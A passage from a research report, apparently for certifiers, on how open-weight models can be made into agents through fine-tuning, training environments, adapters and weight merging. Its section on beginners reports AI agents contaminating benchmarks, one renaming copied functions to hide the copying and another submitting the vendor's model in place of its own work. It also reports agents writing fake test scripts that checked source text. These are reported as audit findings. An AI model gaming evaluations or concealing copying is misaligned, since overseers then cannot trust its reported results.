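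*ParetoRSI-Gym* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) fixed the training program and had agents choose the data and a few settings for models of three to seven billion parameters. The best agent raised scores on unseen tests by an average of 2.3 points across five subjects, but its final models were worse at mathematics than the starting models. In seven of the nine pairings of agent and starting model, an earlier training round produced a better model than the fifth and last round, judged by the tests whose results the agent could see.

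### People without training experience

Every agent in PostTrainBench relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning with public data, and all ten in *RSI Arena* began with it. SERA uses the same method, and its code and trajectories are public. This suggests that a beginner with a strong AI agent could plausibly have it repeat SERA's recipe to produce a software agent, though none of these studies tried it. Reinforcement learning looks less accessible. In PostTrainBench, only the Claude agents used it, always after fine-tuning and on tasks with simple right answers, and the agents in *Athanor* started with code for it.

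A beginner who can't read training code may also see a good score and be unable to tell whether the agent has done the job. Rank and colleagues used a language model to check for cheating and found 23 cases of likely contamination among the agents they audited. Some agents had trained on the benchmark's questions. Claude Opus 4.6, the best performer, accounted for 12 of the cases in 84 runs, and once renamed functions in copied problems, which made the copying harder to spot. After its own attempts produced garbage, Kimi K2.5 submitted the vendor's instruction-tuned model instead.

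Mistakes can also happen when the person forgets to ask for something. The instructions in *RSI Arena* did not mention safety, and three of the ten models gave more help with harmful requests than the base model did. In *Athanor*, the agents checked the format and difficulty of their training data but rarely checked whether its answers were correct.

An individual developer who publishes as Danau5tin built software for *Terminal-Bench-RL* to train command-line agents by reinforcement learning on as many as 32 H100s. The developer had earlier trained an agent to use a calculator, and used Claude Opus 4 to write and check training tasks for the larger project. The full training run was too expensive, according to the project's announcement. Without further training, Qwen3-32B in the developer's new scaffold outscored a rival agent built on a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a public leaderboard.

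These are the developer's own claims, and without the training run it is unclear whether the software would have improved the model. But the case suggests that one determined person could assemble the system in 2025, before today's agents were available to help. It is weak evidence about beginners, since the developer already had some experience. None of the work described here compares beginners with experts or measures how much an AI agent helps a beginner.

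There is also little evidence for large models. In these tests, AI agents trained models with at most 30 billion parameters, and the largest used only about three billion of them for each token. Tinker accepts much larger models, but that shows only that a customer can start a training run on one. An evaluator estimating what a later modifier could do should still assume that the modifier has help from a capable AI agent, because the modifier no longer has to write the training code alone.

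## Are training environments the scarce ingredient?

Even with rented machines and an AI agent to write the training code, a developer still needs environments where the model can practise. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *daVinci-Env*, call building these environments at scale a critical bottleneck for coding agents and say the cost shuts out most academic groups. If they are right, turning a tool model into an agent is harder than one would expect from the GPU bill alone, and harder still for work that leaves fewer public records than programming does.

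### The parts of an environment

The environment for the calendar bug has a starting state, a set of allowed actions, a reset and a checker, here the set of tests. The starting state is the library before the repair, with the right versions of Python and every package the library depends on. The reset discards the agent's changes so the next attempt begins from the same state.

Most teams store the starting state as a container image, a file for starting any number of identical, isolated copies of a computer set up for one codebase. Building these images takes time, and according to *MEnvAgent* (2026), sorting out an old codebase's dependencies can take several hours for a single task.

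The checker is harder to get right, because training rewards anything that passes it. An agent could pass the calendar tests by finding the real fix in the project's later history. In *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) therefore delete every later change from the copy of the project before an agent starts. Tests can also fail to match the task. Fu and colleagues found an issue that called for checking a code version's full identifier, but the tests accepted its first seven characters.

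Software is the easy case because programmers have already produced most of these parts for their own purposes. A pull request on GitHub, a site that hosts open-source projects, often links to the issue it resolves and comes with tests. The issue can serve as the task, the change as a model answer and the tests as the checker. A builder can verify the tests by running them on the old code, where they should fail, and on the fixed code, where they should pass. Few other kinds of work leave a problem, its solution and an automatic test in one public record.

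AI agents can now build training environments, but some of the checking scripts they write don't actually test the code. In *SWE-Universe*, Alibaba's Qwen team had agents write a script for each pull request that would tell the code before the fix from the code after it. Some scripts did this by searching the source files for the text of the fix, without running any code. A model trained against such a script could earn its reward by pasting in the expected words. The team had a language model inspect every script and reject the fake tests while the building agent was still working. On 320 trial pull requests, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a script that told the two versions apart 85% of the time, but it wrote a genuine test only 78% of the time.

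### From 2,400 tasks to 800,000

SWE-Gym, an early collection, has 2,400 tasks, each configured by hand and stored in its own image. Together they fill about 6 terabytes, according to *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026). R2E-Gym, which supplied the tasks for DeepSWE, draws on past code changes and builds its environments automatically. SWE-smith starts from codebases that already run and uses a language model to insert bugs into them. Hundreds of tasks can then share an image, so 50,000 tasks take up only 295 gigabytes. However, an agent trained on artificial bugs may learn less about the ones people make.

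Liang and colleagues built SWE-Next from real code changes and had to discard 98% of them. Three-quarters did not affect the test results, and another fifth failed while the tests were running. Black, a Python code formatter, yielded no tasks from 294 candidates. To save space, the team used one image for all changes made to a codebase within the same three months and copied in the exact code at the start of each run. They estimate that separate images would have taken about 31 terabytes instead of 639 gigabytes.

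| Collection | Origin of the tasks | Tasks | Codebases | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | Real issues, configured by hand | About 2,400 | 11 | 6 TB |
| R2E-Gym (subset) | Past code changes, built by program | About 4,600 | 10 | 4 TB |
| SWE-smith | Bugs inserted by a language model | About 50,000 | 128 | 295 GB |
| SWE-Next | Past code changes that improved test results | 2,308 | 311 | 639 GB |
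| OpenSWE | Real issues, built by AI agents | 45,320 | About 12,800 | Not given |
| SWE-Universe | Real pull requests, built by AI agents | 807,693 | 52,960 | Not given |

To create OpenSWE, Fu and colleagues ran agents on about 572,000 pull requests. In two weeks on 64 machines, the agents built a working environment for 8% of them. The Qwen team narrowed 33 million pull requests to about a million and built working environments for roughly three-quarters of those. The team acknowledges that some of its task descriptions are ambiguous and that some tests don't match the task.

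A model can write tests for a repository that has none, though the yield is low. Wang and colleagues, whose SWE-Dev project trained agents by imitation, started with 26,000 issues and obtained 2,097 test functions that failed on the old code and passed on the new. They blame most of the unsuccessful attempts on trouble setting up the codebases.

For imitation, the origin of the tasks may not matter much. Liang and colleagues trained the same seven-billion-parameter model separately on 400 successful runs from their own tasks and 400 from R2E-Gym, using the same teacher for both. The model scored 8.2% and 7.8% respectively on SWE-bench Verified, a difference of two issues out of 500. They read this as support for their method, but one would also expect similar scores if the two collections were equally good.

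### What the building costs

Fu and colleagues report what their project cost, which few teams do. They spent $891,000 on the 45,320 environments, or about $20 each. That comes to roughly $40 per hour for each of the 64 machines, far more than a server of that size normally costs to rent. Most of the money therefore probably paid for the language model that built the environments, and the cost should fall as such models get cheaper to run.

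They then spent $576,000 on teacher runs and selection. GLM-4.7 attempted each task four times, and the team kept successful runs only from tasks the model solved once or twice, reasoning that these were neither too easy nor too hard. The final training set had about 13,000 trajectories from 9,000 environments, leaving four-fifths of the environments unused. In total, each trajectory in the set cost about $113. SERA's trajectories cost 17 cents each with a similar teacher, and its team found no clear benefit from checking them.

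The expensive data did produce a better agent. Fu and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model solved 62.4% of SWE-bench Verified, eight points more than SERA's best, at more than 300 times the cost. The student models and test settings differed, so the data may not account for the whole gap. Fu and colleagues also published the environments, so others can use them without paying either sum.

### Training without running the code

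Ludwig and colleagues tested how much a model can learn with almost no environments. In the stage they call SWE-ZERO, the teacher, Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked on real issues in the same sandbox setup for every task. It could read, search and edit the files, but the sandbox lacked the packages needed to execute them, and the teacher was instructed not to try. A filter removed the 35% of runs in which it tried anyway. The team generated more than a million runs this way and kept 300,000, two for each of 150,000 tasks.

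In the SWE-HERO stage, the teacher made about 13,000 further runs in full containers that other groups had already built. The team did not check whether these runs had solved their tasks.

Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct solved 62.2% of SWE-bench Verified after training on both sets in turn, up from about 7% before this training. It scored 57.5% after the first stage alone and 55.7% when trained only on the 13,000 runs with working code. Most of the gain was therefore available with 13,000 existing environments, or without any environments. The 300,000 extra runs helped more in other programming languages, where they raised the score from 30.8% to 44.1%, even though all the training tasks were in Python.

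Neither stage needed a checker, the hardest part of an environment to build. But the method depends on a teacher that can already repair code without running it. Qwen3-Coder-480B solves 59.4% of SWE-bench Verified in that condition, and it probably learned to do so partly by practicing in environments that its developers built. If so, the method still relies on those environments indirectly, but its users don't have to build them because the developers released the model for free. A million runs of a large teacher would also cost about $110,000, at the roughly 11 cents that SERA's team paid for each GLM-4.6 run.

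Ludwig and colleagues also found diminishing returns. With a 14-billion-parameter student, going from 4,000 training tasks to 150,000 raised the score from 42.1% to 49.1%.

Reinforcement learning needs a way to check the model's work, but both public runs on Qwen3-32B used only 4,500 tasks from R2E-Gym, which anyone can download.

### Letting a model play the computer

A language model can also simulate part of the environment. In *SWE-World* (2026), the agent reads and edits real files, which takes little compute, but a second model predicts what the program and its tests would return. That model learns from records of agents working in real containers. Training then doesn't require building, storing or starting a container image for each task.

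The approach requires fewer real environments but still needs some, because the simulator has to learn from real records. It also makes faulty work more likely to pass the check. If the simulator wrongly predicts that the calendar tests would pass, reinforcement learning will reward a bad patch. A simulator should be most reliable in domains with plentiful real records, such as software, and least reliable where records are scarce and a simulator is most needed.

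### Websites, between the two

Websites are harder to train on than code because nobody can reset a live shop after an agent has placed an order, so researchers run their own copies. WebArena, a common benchmark, consists of six such copies, including a forum, a shop and its administration panel. The copies give an agent a starting state, actions and a reset. The benchmark's 812 tasks also have programmed checks, but new tasks written for training do not have them.

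In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) used a language model to fill that gap. Gemini 3 Pro explored the six sites in the role of 250 invented users, wrote 3,000 tasks, and noted what success on each should look like. It then attempted the tasks without seeing those notes. Afterward, it used the notes to judge each attempt and passed 2,322 of them.

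Training on those attempts raised Qwen3.5-9B's score from 31.0% to 41.5% on WebArena tasks that other people had written, compared with 51.2% for the teacher. The student also improved on ServiceNow, an office platform that none of the six sites resembles. On short jobs there, such as creating a record or filtering a list, its score rose from 33.3% to 51.5%. On longer jobs it rose only from 2.2% to 9.7%, while the teacher scored 41.6%.

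Checking the attempts mattered here, unlike in SERA. A student trained on all 2,999 attempts, including the failures, scored 37.0%, no better than one trained on 715 approved attempts. Lù and Reddy have not measured how often the judge approves a failed attempt. The same model made and judged the attempts, so it may have missed some errors both times.

Training on six sites produced a useful gain, but adding more trajectories from those sites helped less over time. Going from 285 to 715 trajectories added 5.0 points, while going from 1,430 to 2,322 added 1.3. Lù and Reddy expect little from more runs on the same sites without new ways of generating tasks. Each new site would need a working copy, and a company's internal software may be hard for an outsider to copy.

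### Work with slow or private feedback

Finance, laboratory work and real computer networks each lack at least one of the four parts, though the difficulty differs. A trading environment is easy to start and reset because old prices can be replayed, but a replayed market doesn't react to the agent's own trades, and profit over a few weeks is weak evidence of skill. In a laboratory, every attempt uses up materials, and a spoiled sample can't be restored. Cao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning run on software made about 64,000 attempts, which would take a laboratory almost two years at 100 experiments a day.

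Networks are closer to software, because a builder can copy one into virtual machines and check automatically whether an agent reached a particular file. But the copy contains only the faults and defences the builder thought to include, and practising on a real network requires its owner's consent.

These obstacles apply mainly to reinforcement learning. If a strong model can already do the task, a trainer can use it as a teacher for imitation instead, as long as it has somewhere safe to act. Environments are scarcest for tasks that no available teacher can do well.

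### Specialised and general agents

The evidence suggests that environments are not scarce for training a specialised software agent. Models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, trained by imitation on mostly public tasks or on runs that executed no code, have reached between 50% and 68% on SWE-bench Verified. Web results suggest the same for short jobs on common kinds of site, but they come from models of at most nine billion parameters.

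More environments seem to keep helping above that level. Fu and colleagues found no plateau, though their scores rose with the logarithm of training steps, so each further gain of the same size required doubling the training. The Qwen team trained an 80-billion-parameter model on 500,000 successful runs from their environments, which raised its score from 50.3% to over 61%. They also report 75.3% for their flagship, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, but give no score for it without this training. A developer trying to outperform the best available teacher probably does need many environments, and the Qwen team could build theirs on a cloud company's machines.

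General agency is a different matter, because skill learned in one domain transfers only weakly to others. Cao and colleagues' software training added one to three points on web and command-line tasks. Fu and colleagues report larger gains outside software, including 12 points on a mathematics test, but their tests asked for single answers. They also started from base models, so some of the improvement may come from learning to answer questions at all.

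The supply of environments, or of recorded runs, across many domains therefore probably does limit how general a converted agent can become. No experiment has tested this directly by training one model in environments from dozens of unrelated fields and measuring it on others. A certifier should assume that a modifier has tens of thousands of software environments for free, and should ask which other domains have public ones. The answer can change after a model's release, since anyone can use OpenSWE's 45,320 environments to modify a model published years earlier.

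## How far does the original model limit the agent made from it?

Someone with rented machines and thousands of training environments still has to start from weights that somebody else trained. If those weights determine how capable the agent can become, a certifier could estimate the limit when the model is released and worry less about what happens afterwards.

One claim about post-training is that it draws out ability the model already has, and another is that it adds ability the model lacked. The difference matters to a certifier, who can search for hidden ability by testing the model thoroughly before release. But added ability comes from the modifier's data, tasks and teacher, so no test of the released weights can reveal it.

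Repeated attempts help to show whether training added an ability or drew out one the model already had. Suppose a model fixes the calendar bug in 2 of 100 attempts before training and in 60 of 100 after. The released model could already make the repair, and training made it do so more often. If the released model had failed every time, the training would seem to have added something. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Training that only draws out existing ability raises pass@1 but barely changes pass@k at large k, while training that adds ability raises both.

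A model can fail the test even if it has the ability, because it may succeed only rarely. A model that succeeds with probability p on each attempt fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. If p is 1.2%, the chance of 256 failures in a row is about 5%. A run of 256 failures therefore shows only that the model's success rate is probably below about 1.2%.

### Does reinforcement learning exceed the original model?

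Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this test on mathematics, programming and visual problems in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The models trained by reinforcement learning did better on a single attempt, but the original models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark once k, the number of attempts, reached the tens or hundreds. On one of these benchmarks, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems before reinforcement learning than after it, with 128 attempts at each.

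A model can reach a correct number by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind rare successes. They looked at the hardest questions the original model could solve in a set of school mathematics problems. It answered 25 correctly, and for 24 of those at least one attempt had sound reasoning. The pattern was the same in programming, where lucky guesses are much less likely because a solution must pass a set of tests.

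Further training narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. In one run, the share of training problems it solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. The training made the rewarded kinds of answer more common and unusual answers rarer, but some problems could only be solved with an unusual answer.

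Yue and colleagues conclude that the original model sets an upper bound on what current reinforcement learning can achieve. That bound still leaves plenty of room for improvement. With each of the six training algorithms they tried, the trained model's single-attempt score was more than 40 points below what the untrained model achieved in 256 attempts. A better algorithm could therefore improve the model greatly without enabling it to solve any problem that the original model can't solve in many attempts.

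Later work disputes the bound. *ProRL* (2025), by Liu and colleagues, reports that longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model solves. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, accept Yue and colleagues' finding for ordinary training and trace it to the hardest problems, on which every attempt fails and the model learns nothing. They have the model attempt each training problem 256 times to find the ones at the edge of its ability. A teacher writes worked solutions to 20 of these, and the model trains on the solutions before going through ordinary reinforcement learning. The cycle runs three times.

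Cai and colleagues tested this on five models of seven or eight billion parameters. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points across three mathematics benchmarks, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The retrained models solved 226 of the 538 problems that the untrained models had failed in all 256 attempts. But they left 350 problems unsolved, so they must have failed 38 that the untrained models had solved.

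These results are weaker evidence for reinforcement learning than the paper's title suggests, because a teacher supplied solutions the model lacked. The main comparison doesn't include a model trained only on the teacher's solutions. Some of the scores are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which its developers built for long mathematical reasoning, solved only 15.2% of a standard set of 500 problems with one attempt at each. The test may have cut off its answers or misread them. If so, some of the gain could come from learning to finish before the cutoff.

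The effect of ordinary reinforcement learning also varied by model. It raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on a 2025 competition set from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly more than the method with a teacher did. But it lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on the 500 problems from 73.6% to 55.4%. The original model therefore doesn't always set a fixed limit, but nobody has shown a reliable way to exceed it without a teacher.

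None of these experiments trained agents that act, see the result and act again. Yue and colleagues suggest that such interaction may be what reinforcement learning needs to produce something new.

### The teacher's ceiling

A model can gain ability by imitating a stronger one. Yue and colleagues compared a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model with a version trained on reasoning written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. The version trained on that reasoning solved more problems at every number of attempts tested.

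How much a student gains depends on the teacher, because the student learns to reproduce the teacher's choices and gets no reward for better ones. It also depends on the student. In SERA, Shen and colleagues trained the same 32-billion-parameter model with two teachers. GLM-4.5-Air scores 50.5% on SWE-bench Verified, and its student reached 46.6%. GLM-4.6 scores 60.8%, and its student reached 49.5%, so a teacher that was ten points better raised the student's score by only three. An eight-billion-parameter student scored 31.7% with either teacher.

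SERA's students trained on a single codebase are at best a partial exception. They slightly outperformed their teacher on two of the three codebases, but with a longer context window the teacher led by 2 points on Django, 8 on Sympy and 13 on Sphinx. Shen and colleagues attribute the students' lead to knowledge of the codebase stored in their weights, whereas the teacher has only what fits in its context window. But on Sympy, training on 10,000 trajectories from other codebases was enough to match the teacher's 48.9%. Specialisation may help a small model match its teacher on familiar code, but it doesn't make the model better in general.

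### The same recipe at different sizes

The table gives SWE-bench Verified scores for imitation recipes applied to models of several sizes. Most of the scores come from a comparison by Ludwig and colleagues, whose own recipe is SWE-HERO. SWE-Lego, another 2026 recipe, combines real code changes with artificial bugs.

| Recipe | 7 or 8 billion parameters | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
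| SWE-Gym | 10.6% | 16.4% | 20.6% |
| R2E-Gym | 19.0% | 26.8% | 34.4% |
| SERA | 31.7% | Not given | 49.5% |
| SWE-Lego | 42.2% | Not given | 52.6% |
| SWE-HERO | 52.7% | 60.8% | 62.2% |

The larger model did better under every recipe, but size mattered less as the recipes improved. The largest SWE-Gym model scored almost twice as high as the smallest, while the largest SWE-HERO model scored only 18% higher than its smallest. Some of this may be because SWE-HERO's teacher limited its larger students, which were already close to the teacher's score of 69.6%.

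The training recipe mattered more than the model's size. According to Ahmad and colleagues, SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and SWE-HERO all started from the published weights of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, but their agents scored 20.6%, 34.4% and 62.2% respectively. Different scaffolds and context windows explain part of the spread. Even so, an evaluator who had used the first recipe to estimate the model's limit would have underestimated it by a factor of three.

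The SkyRL project's scores of 9.4% at eight billion parameters and 39.4% at 32 billion don't isolate the effect of model size in reinforcement learning, because the recipes also differed. In *SkyRL-v0*, Cao, Hegde and colleagues trained the smaller model on about 300 examples. In a later project, Cao and colleagues trained the larger one on 4,500 tasks and gave it a code-search tool.

The smaller model also had few successes to learn from. It started at 3.6%, so only about a quarter of groups of eight attempts would contain a success, compared with about nine in ten for the larger model. Xu and colleagues gave the same small model about 8,000 tasks and gained little, so more tasks alone don't solve this problem. But a lack of early successes can't be the whole explanation. A 14-billion-parameter model in *SkyRL-v0* started at 18.0%, which should have given it plenty of successes, and rose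 only to 21.6%. The small number of examples probably held it back.

The 9.4% is in any case not the small model's limit, since SERA's training by imitation took the same model to 31.7%.

### Errors over a long task

A small model might still fail on long tasks because it has more chances to go wrong. Suppose each step goes right 97% of the time and a single wrong step ruins the task. The model would then finish a 20-step task about 54% of the time (0.97²⁰) and a 100-step task about 5% of the time.

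Real agents do better than this because they can notice and fix mistakes. One that edits the wrong function in the calendar library may see the tests fail and go back. If an agent errs on 3% of steps but repairs four out of five errors, only 0.6% of steps contain an error that makes the task fail. It then finishes 20-step tasks about 89% of the time and 100-step tasks about 55% of the time. When the rate of these fatal errors, e, is small, an agent has an even chance of finishing a task of roughly 0.69 / e steps. Cutting e to a fifth therefore multiplies that length by about five.

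This makes the dispute over reinforcement learning less reassuring for a certifier. An agent that finishes a 100-step task 5% of the time would finish it at least once in 64 attempts about 96% of the time, so the task would count as within its ability under pass@64. Training that raised its success rate to 55% would add nothing by that measure. But that increase would account for most of the difference between a tool and an agent for a user who wants to leave it alone with the task.

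The user could instead run the untrained model 64 times, but would then have to pick out a successful attempt. Ludwig and colleagues had public checking models choose among 16 patches for each issue. The share of issues solved was about 15 percentage points lower than if the checking models had always picked a working patch when there was one.

There are few direct measurements of small converted agents on long tasks, and they don't separate length from difficulty. Ludwig and colleagues found that the more turns an issue took, the less often their agents solved it. Ahmad and colleagues' best student reached at least three-quarters of either teacher's score on SWE-bench Verified, where the teachers scored 72.0% and 80.2%. It reached only about two-thirds on the harder SWE-bench Pro, where the teachers scored 53.6% and 55.4%. In one scaffold, it also got stuck in loops in 5 to 10% of cases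 and used up its turns.

Lù and Reddy's web agent had the sharpest drop, completing about half of the short jobs on an office platform but fewer than a tenth of the longer ones. *AgentGym-RL*, which presents a framework for training agents in many kinds of environment, also reports that standard reinforcement-learning methods often perform poorly in long interactions.

Some of the limit on length comes from how much the model can read at once. Shen and colleagues list Devstral-Small-2 at 50.0% with a context window of about 32,000 tokens and 68.0% with 256,000. Both tests use the same weights, so a certifier who tests with a short window will underestimate what someone with more memory can get from the model.

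### What a cap on general ability would do

A regime that allows tools could also cap the general ability of open-weight models, for instance by limiting their size or training compute, which would make the resulting agents weaker. Smaller models do worse than larger ones trained with the same recipe, and the evidence suggests that they fall further behind on long or difficult work. Fine-tuning doesn't always make up for missing ability. For example, OpenAI tried to raise an open-weight model's cyber skill by fine-tuning it and failed.

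The regulator would have to set the cap well below the level that worries it, because training recipes improve after a model's release and stronger teacher models appear. Size would also be a poor measure of ability. A seven-billion-parameter model trained with SWE-HERO's recipe outscores several 32-billion-parameter models from other groups, including DeepSWE, and a model that small can run on a good laptop. A cap low enough to rule out useful software agents would therefore exclude most of the open models people now use as tools.

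A cap on ability also can't separate tools from agents. A model uses the same programming knowledge to explain the leap-year bug as an agent uses to repair it. Proposals like Aguirre's are meant to let society keep very capable tools while restricting agents, but a cap on ability would weaken both.

The results are hardest to predict for the strongest open models, because the measurements here come from models of 7 to 32 billion parameters that had much better teachers available. When no better teacher exists, developers have to rely on reinforcement learning. If Yue and colleagues are right, they could then get only what the model can already do on its best attempts. That may be enough to make a capable agent from a model that already writes excellent code when asked.

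## Can the ability to act be distributed as a small add-on file?

Someone who converts a 32-billion-parameter tool model into an agent can publish the full new weights, which take up 64 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. They can also publish only the changes, usually as an adapter file that others attach to the original model. If an adapter can add the ability to act, anyone who has a certified tool model can turn it into an agent by downloading a small file.

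### Two thin matrices

Most of a language model's weights sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves each matrix W as it was and trains a correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

B is tall and narrow, A is short and wide, and their product has the same shape as W. The narrow dimension they share is the rank. If W has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns and the rank is 16, the number of new parameters is

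5,120 × 16 + 16 × 5,120 = 163,840

W has 26,214,400 parameters, so the adapter adds about 0.6%, but its correction can change the matrix's output in only 16 independent directions, whereas full fine-tuning can change it in all 5,120. Training starts with B at zero, so the adapter has no effect at first. Most software also multiplies BA by a constant that sets the correction's strength.

According to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, a rank-1 adapter covering every weight matrix of Llama-3.1-8B has three million parameters. A rank-16 adapter has 48 million and takes up about 96 megabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the model. Training only an adapter also saves memory, which can decide whether a training run is possible. In *Plasticity vs. Rigidity* (2026), researchers used adapters to run reinforcement learning on a processor with 48 gigabytes of memory, which was too little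 for training all the weights.

### When an adapter is enough

Thinking Machines compared adapters of rank 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on Llama and Qwen models. On small and medium-sized sets of instructions and worked solutions, the adapters learned as well as full fine-tuning if certain conditions were met. The adapter has to cover all the layers, since one that covers only the attention matrices, which combine information from different parts of the text, does clearly worse. It also needs a learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) about ten times that of full fine-tuning, and it tolerates large batches less well. The data must not contain more information than the adapter can store.

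The company's rules of thumb suggest that recorded agent runs meet this last condition. Memorising a dataset takes at most about one bit per token, and a network can store about two bits per parameter. The 16,000 trajectories in one of SERA's larger runs contain roughly 123 million tokens written by the teacher, so memorising them would take at most about 62 million parameters, fewer than the roughly 96 million in a rank-32 adapter on an eight-billion-parameter model.

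Reinforcement learning needs even less adapter capacity, because the pass or fail result of each attempt supplies at most one bit. DeepSWE's roughly 102,000 attempts would supply at most that many bits, a small fraction of what a rank-1 adapter can hold. Thinking Machines found that rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, but only on mathematics problems, which the model answers in a single response. The company has a commercial interest in this result, since its Tinker service trains only adapters. *SRPO* (2026) reports a similar result for a method that trains on the model's own attempts. A rank-128 adapter reached 97.8% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning, again on competition mathematics.

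In *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, Laskar, Fu and TN (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on three public tool-calling datasets, once with a rank-32 adapter and once by updating all the weights. They then measured how often the model produced exactly the expected calls.

| Test set | Untrained | Adapter | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM | 76.6% | 88.0% | 80.4% |
| ToolACE | 28.1% | 30.4% | 22.8% |
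| Glaive | 45.3% | 47.6% | 44.1% |

The adapter did better than full fine-tuning on all three, and full fine-tuning left the model worse than before on two of them. Laskar and colleagues think the adapter better preserves the skill the model already had. They compared the two methods at only one model size, but adapters improved on the untrained model in all 18 of their settings, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The test scores the model's calls but doesn't run a task to its end, so it can't show whether the model would recover from a failed call or stop at the right point.

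The one comparison on long web tasks favored full fine-tuning instead. In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 757 recorded runs through copies of news, shopping and encyclopedia sites. Each site has six versions, and the comparison used one of them. The fully fine-tuned model scored 38.5%. Models with adapters of rank 4, 8 and 16 scored well below that, and they tended to stop early and give a wrong answer.

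The cause may be the learning rate rather than a limit of adapters. Ishmam and Marino list a single rate, 0.00001, for their trained models. Laskar and colleagues used that rate for full fine-tuning and ten times that rate for adapters. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer* warns that people often mistakenly keep the old rate when they switch to adapters, and a review, *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), notes that adapters are more sensitive to the learning rate than full fine-tuning is. If the adapters in *TimeWarp* trained at the listed rate, they probably learned too slowly, but their low ranks could also have held them back.

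The same doubt applies to Han's trajectory study, whose adapters never produced a well-formed tool call. Han blames the training data, but the learning rate was also a fifth of the one Laskar and colleagues used for adapters. It is unclear whether the adapter was at fault, because the study had no fully fine-tuned model for comparison. The experiments took only about 150 GPU-hours, using a rank-64 adapter with the frozen weights compressed to four bits each.

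An adapter can also add the ability to act while preserving the model's existing abilities. *Efficient Multimodal Planning Agent for Visual Question-Answering* (2026) describes an agent that plans which searches to make before answering a question about an image. An adapter and full fine-tuning produced about equally good planners, but only the model with the adapter could still answer ordinary questions about images.

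### Adding one model's training to another

An adapter is a special case of a more general operation. Subtracting a model's original weights from its fine-tuned weights leaves a list of the changes that training made, which researchers call a task vector. Adding that list to a second model made from the same original may give it the same skill:

new model = second model + (trained agent − original)

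Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the original, 0.53 in the agent and 0.48 in a chat model trained from the same original. The agent's weight is 0.03 higher than the original's, so the program adds 0.03 to the chat model's weight, making it 0.51. It does this for every weight, with no further training. *Reasoning Vectors* (2025) reports that the subtraction and addition take seconds. It extracted a change that improved reasoning and found that adding it to a compatible model raised scores, while subtracting it lowered the score on a set of school mathematics problems by 11.8%. The test did not cover the ability to act.

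Two studies come closer to agents. *M2A* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combined two models from the same eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 family in several ways. One was a mathematical reasoner that solved 0.2% of SWE-bench Verified, because it thought at length and barely acted. The other was a coding agent that the team had trained on 30,000 examples, which solved 44.0%.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Steps per task |
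|---|---|---|
| Reasoner alone | 0.2% | 9 |
| Agent alone | 44.0% | 175 |
| Plain addition | 47.6% | 87 |
| TIES, which drops small and conflicting changes | 39.0% | 112 |
| DARE, which drops changes at random and enlarges the rest | 22.0% | 69 |
| M2A | 51.2% | 178 |

Wang and colleagues describe this as adding reasoning to an agent. At full strength, adding the agent's training to the reasoner gives the same sum, so plain addition also turns a model that almost never finishes a software task into one that finishes nearly half of them. However, they tuned the strength of each method, and the best score may come from less than full strength. In that case, the result is better described as the agent with part of the reasoner's training added.

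The failures in the table suggest what gets lost. Under plain addition the model took half as many steps and wrote about three times as much reasoning at each one. On GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, the same method lowered the agent's score from 73.3% to 66.1%. The M2A method protects the habit of acting. It records the agent's internal activity around the points where the agent starts or stops reasoning or calls a tool, and finds the directions, Q, that this activity occupies. It then strips the reasoner's changes, D, of everything that would respond in those directions:

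D′ = D (I − QQᵀ)

where I is the matrix that leaves its input unchanged. The result was the best score on both benchmarks, and most of the gain disappeared when Wang and colleagues left this step out. At least in this model, then, a fairly small set of directions seems to matter a great deal for the alternation between thinking and acting.

Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, merged three agents that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning. One wrote code, one called tools and one kept notes on long documents. On a test that requires several tool calls at once, the original model scored 55.0%, the note-keeping agent 48.5% and the tool-calling agent 89.0%. Merging all three by ordinary task arithmetic gave 69.5%.

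Yuan and colleagues trace the loss to averaging. Reinforcement learning had changed only 3.2% of the coding agent's weights and about half of each of the others', often in different places. When only one of three models changed a weight, averaging shrinks that change to a third. Their method keeps such changes at full size and averages only the shared ones, and it scored 91.5%. DARE, which broke the agent in the *M2A* experiment, scored 89.5% here, so a method's performance on one pair of models doesn't reliably predict its performance on another. The test again scored single replies. It used models with seven billion parameters, with a smaller check at three billion.

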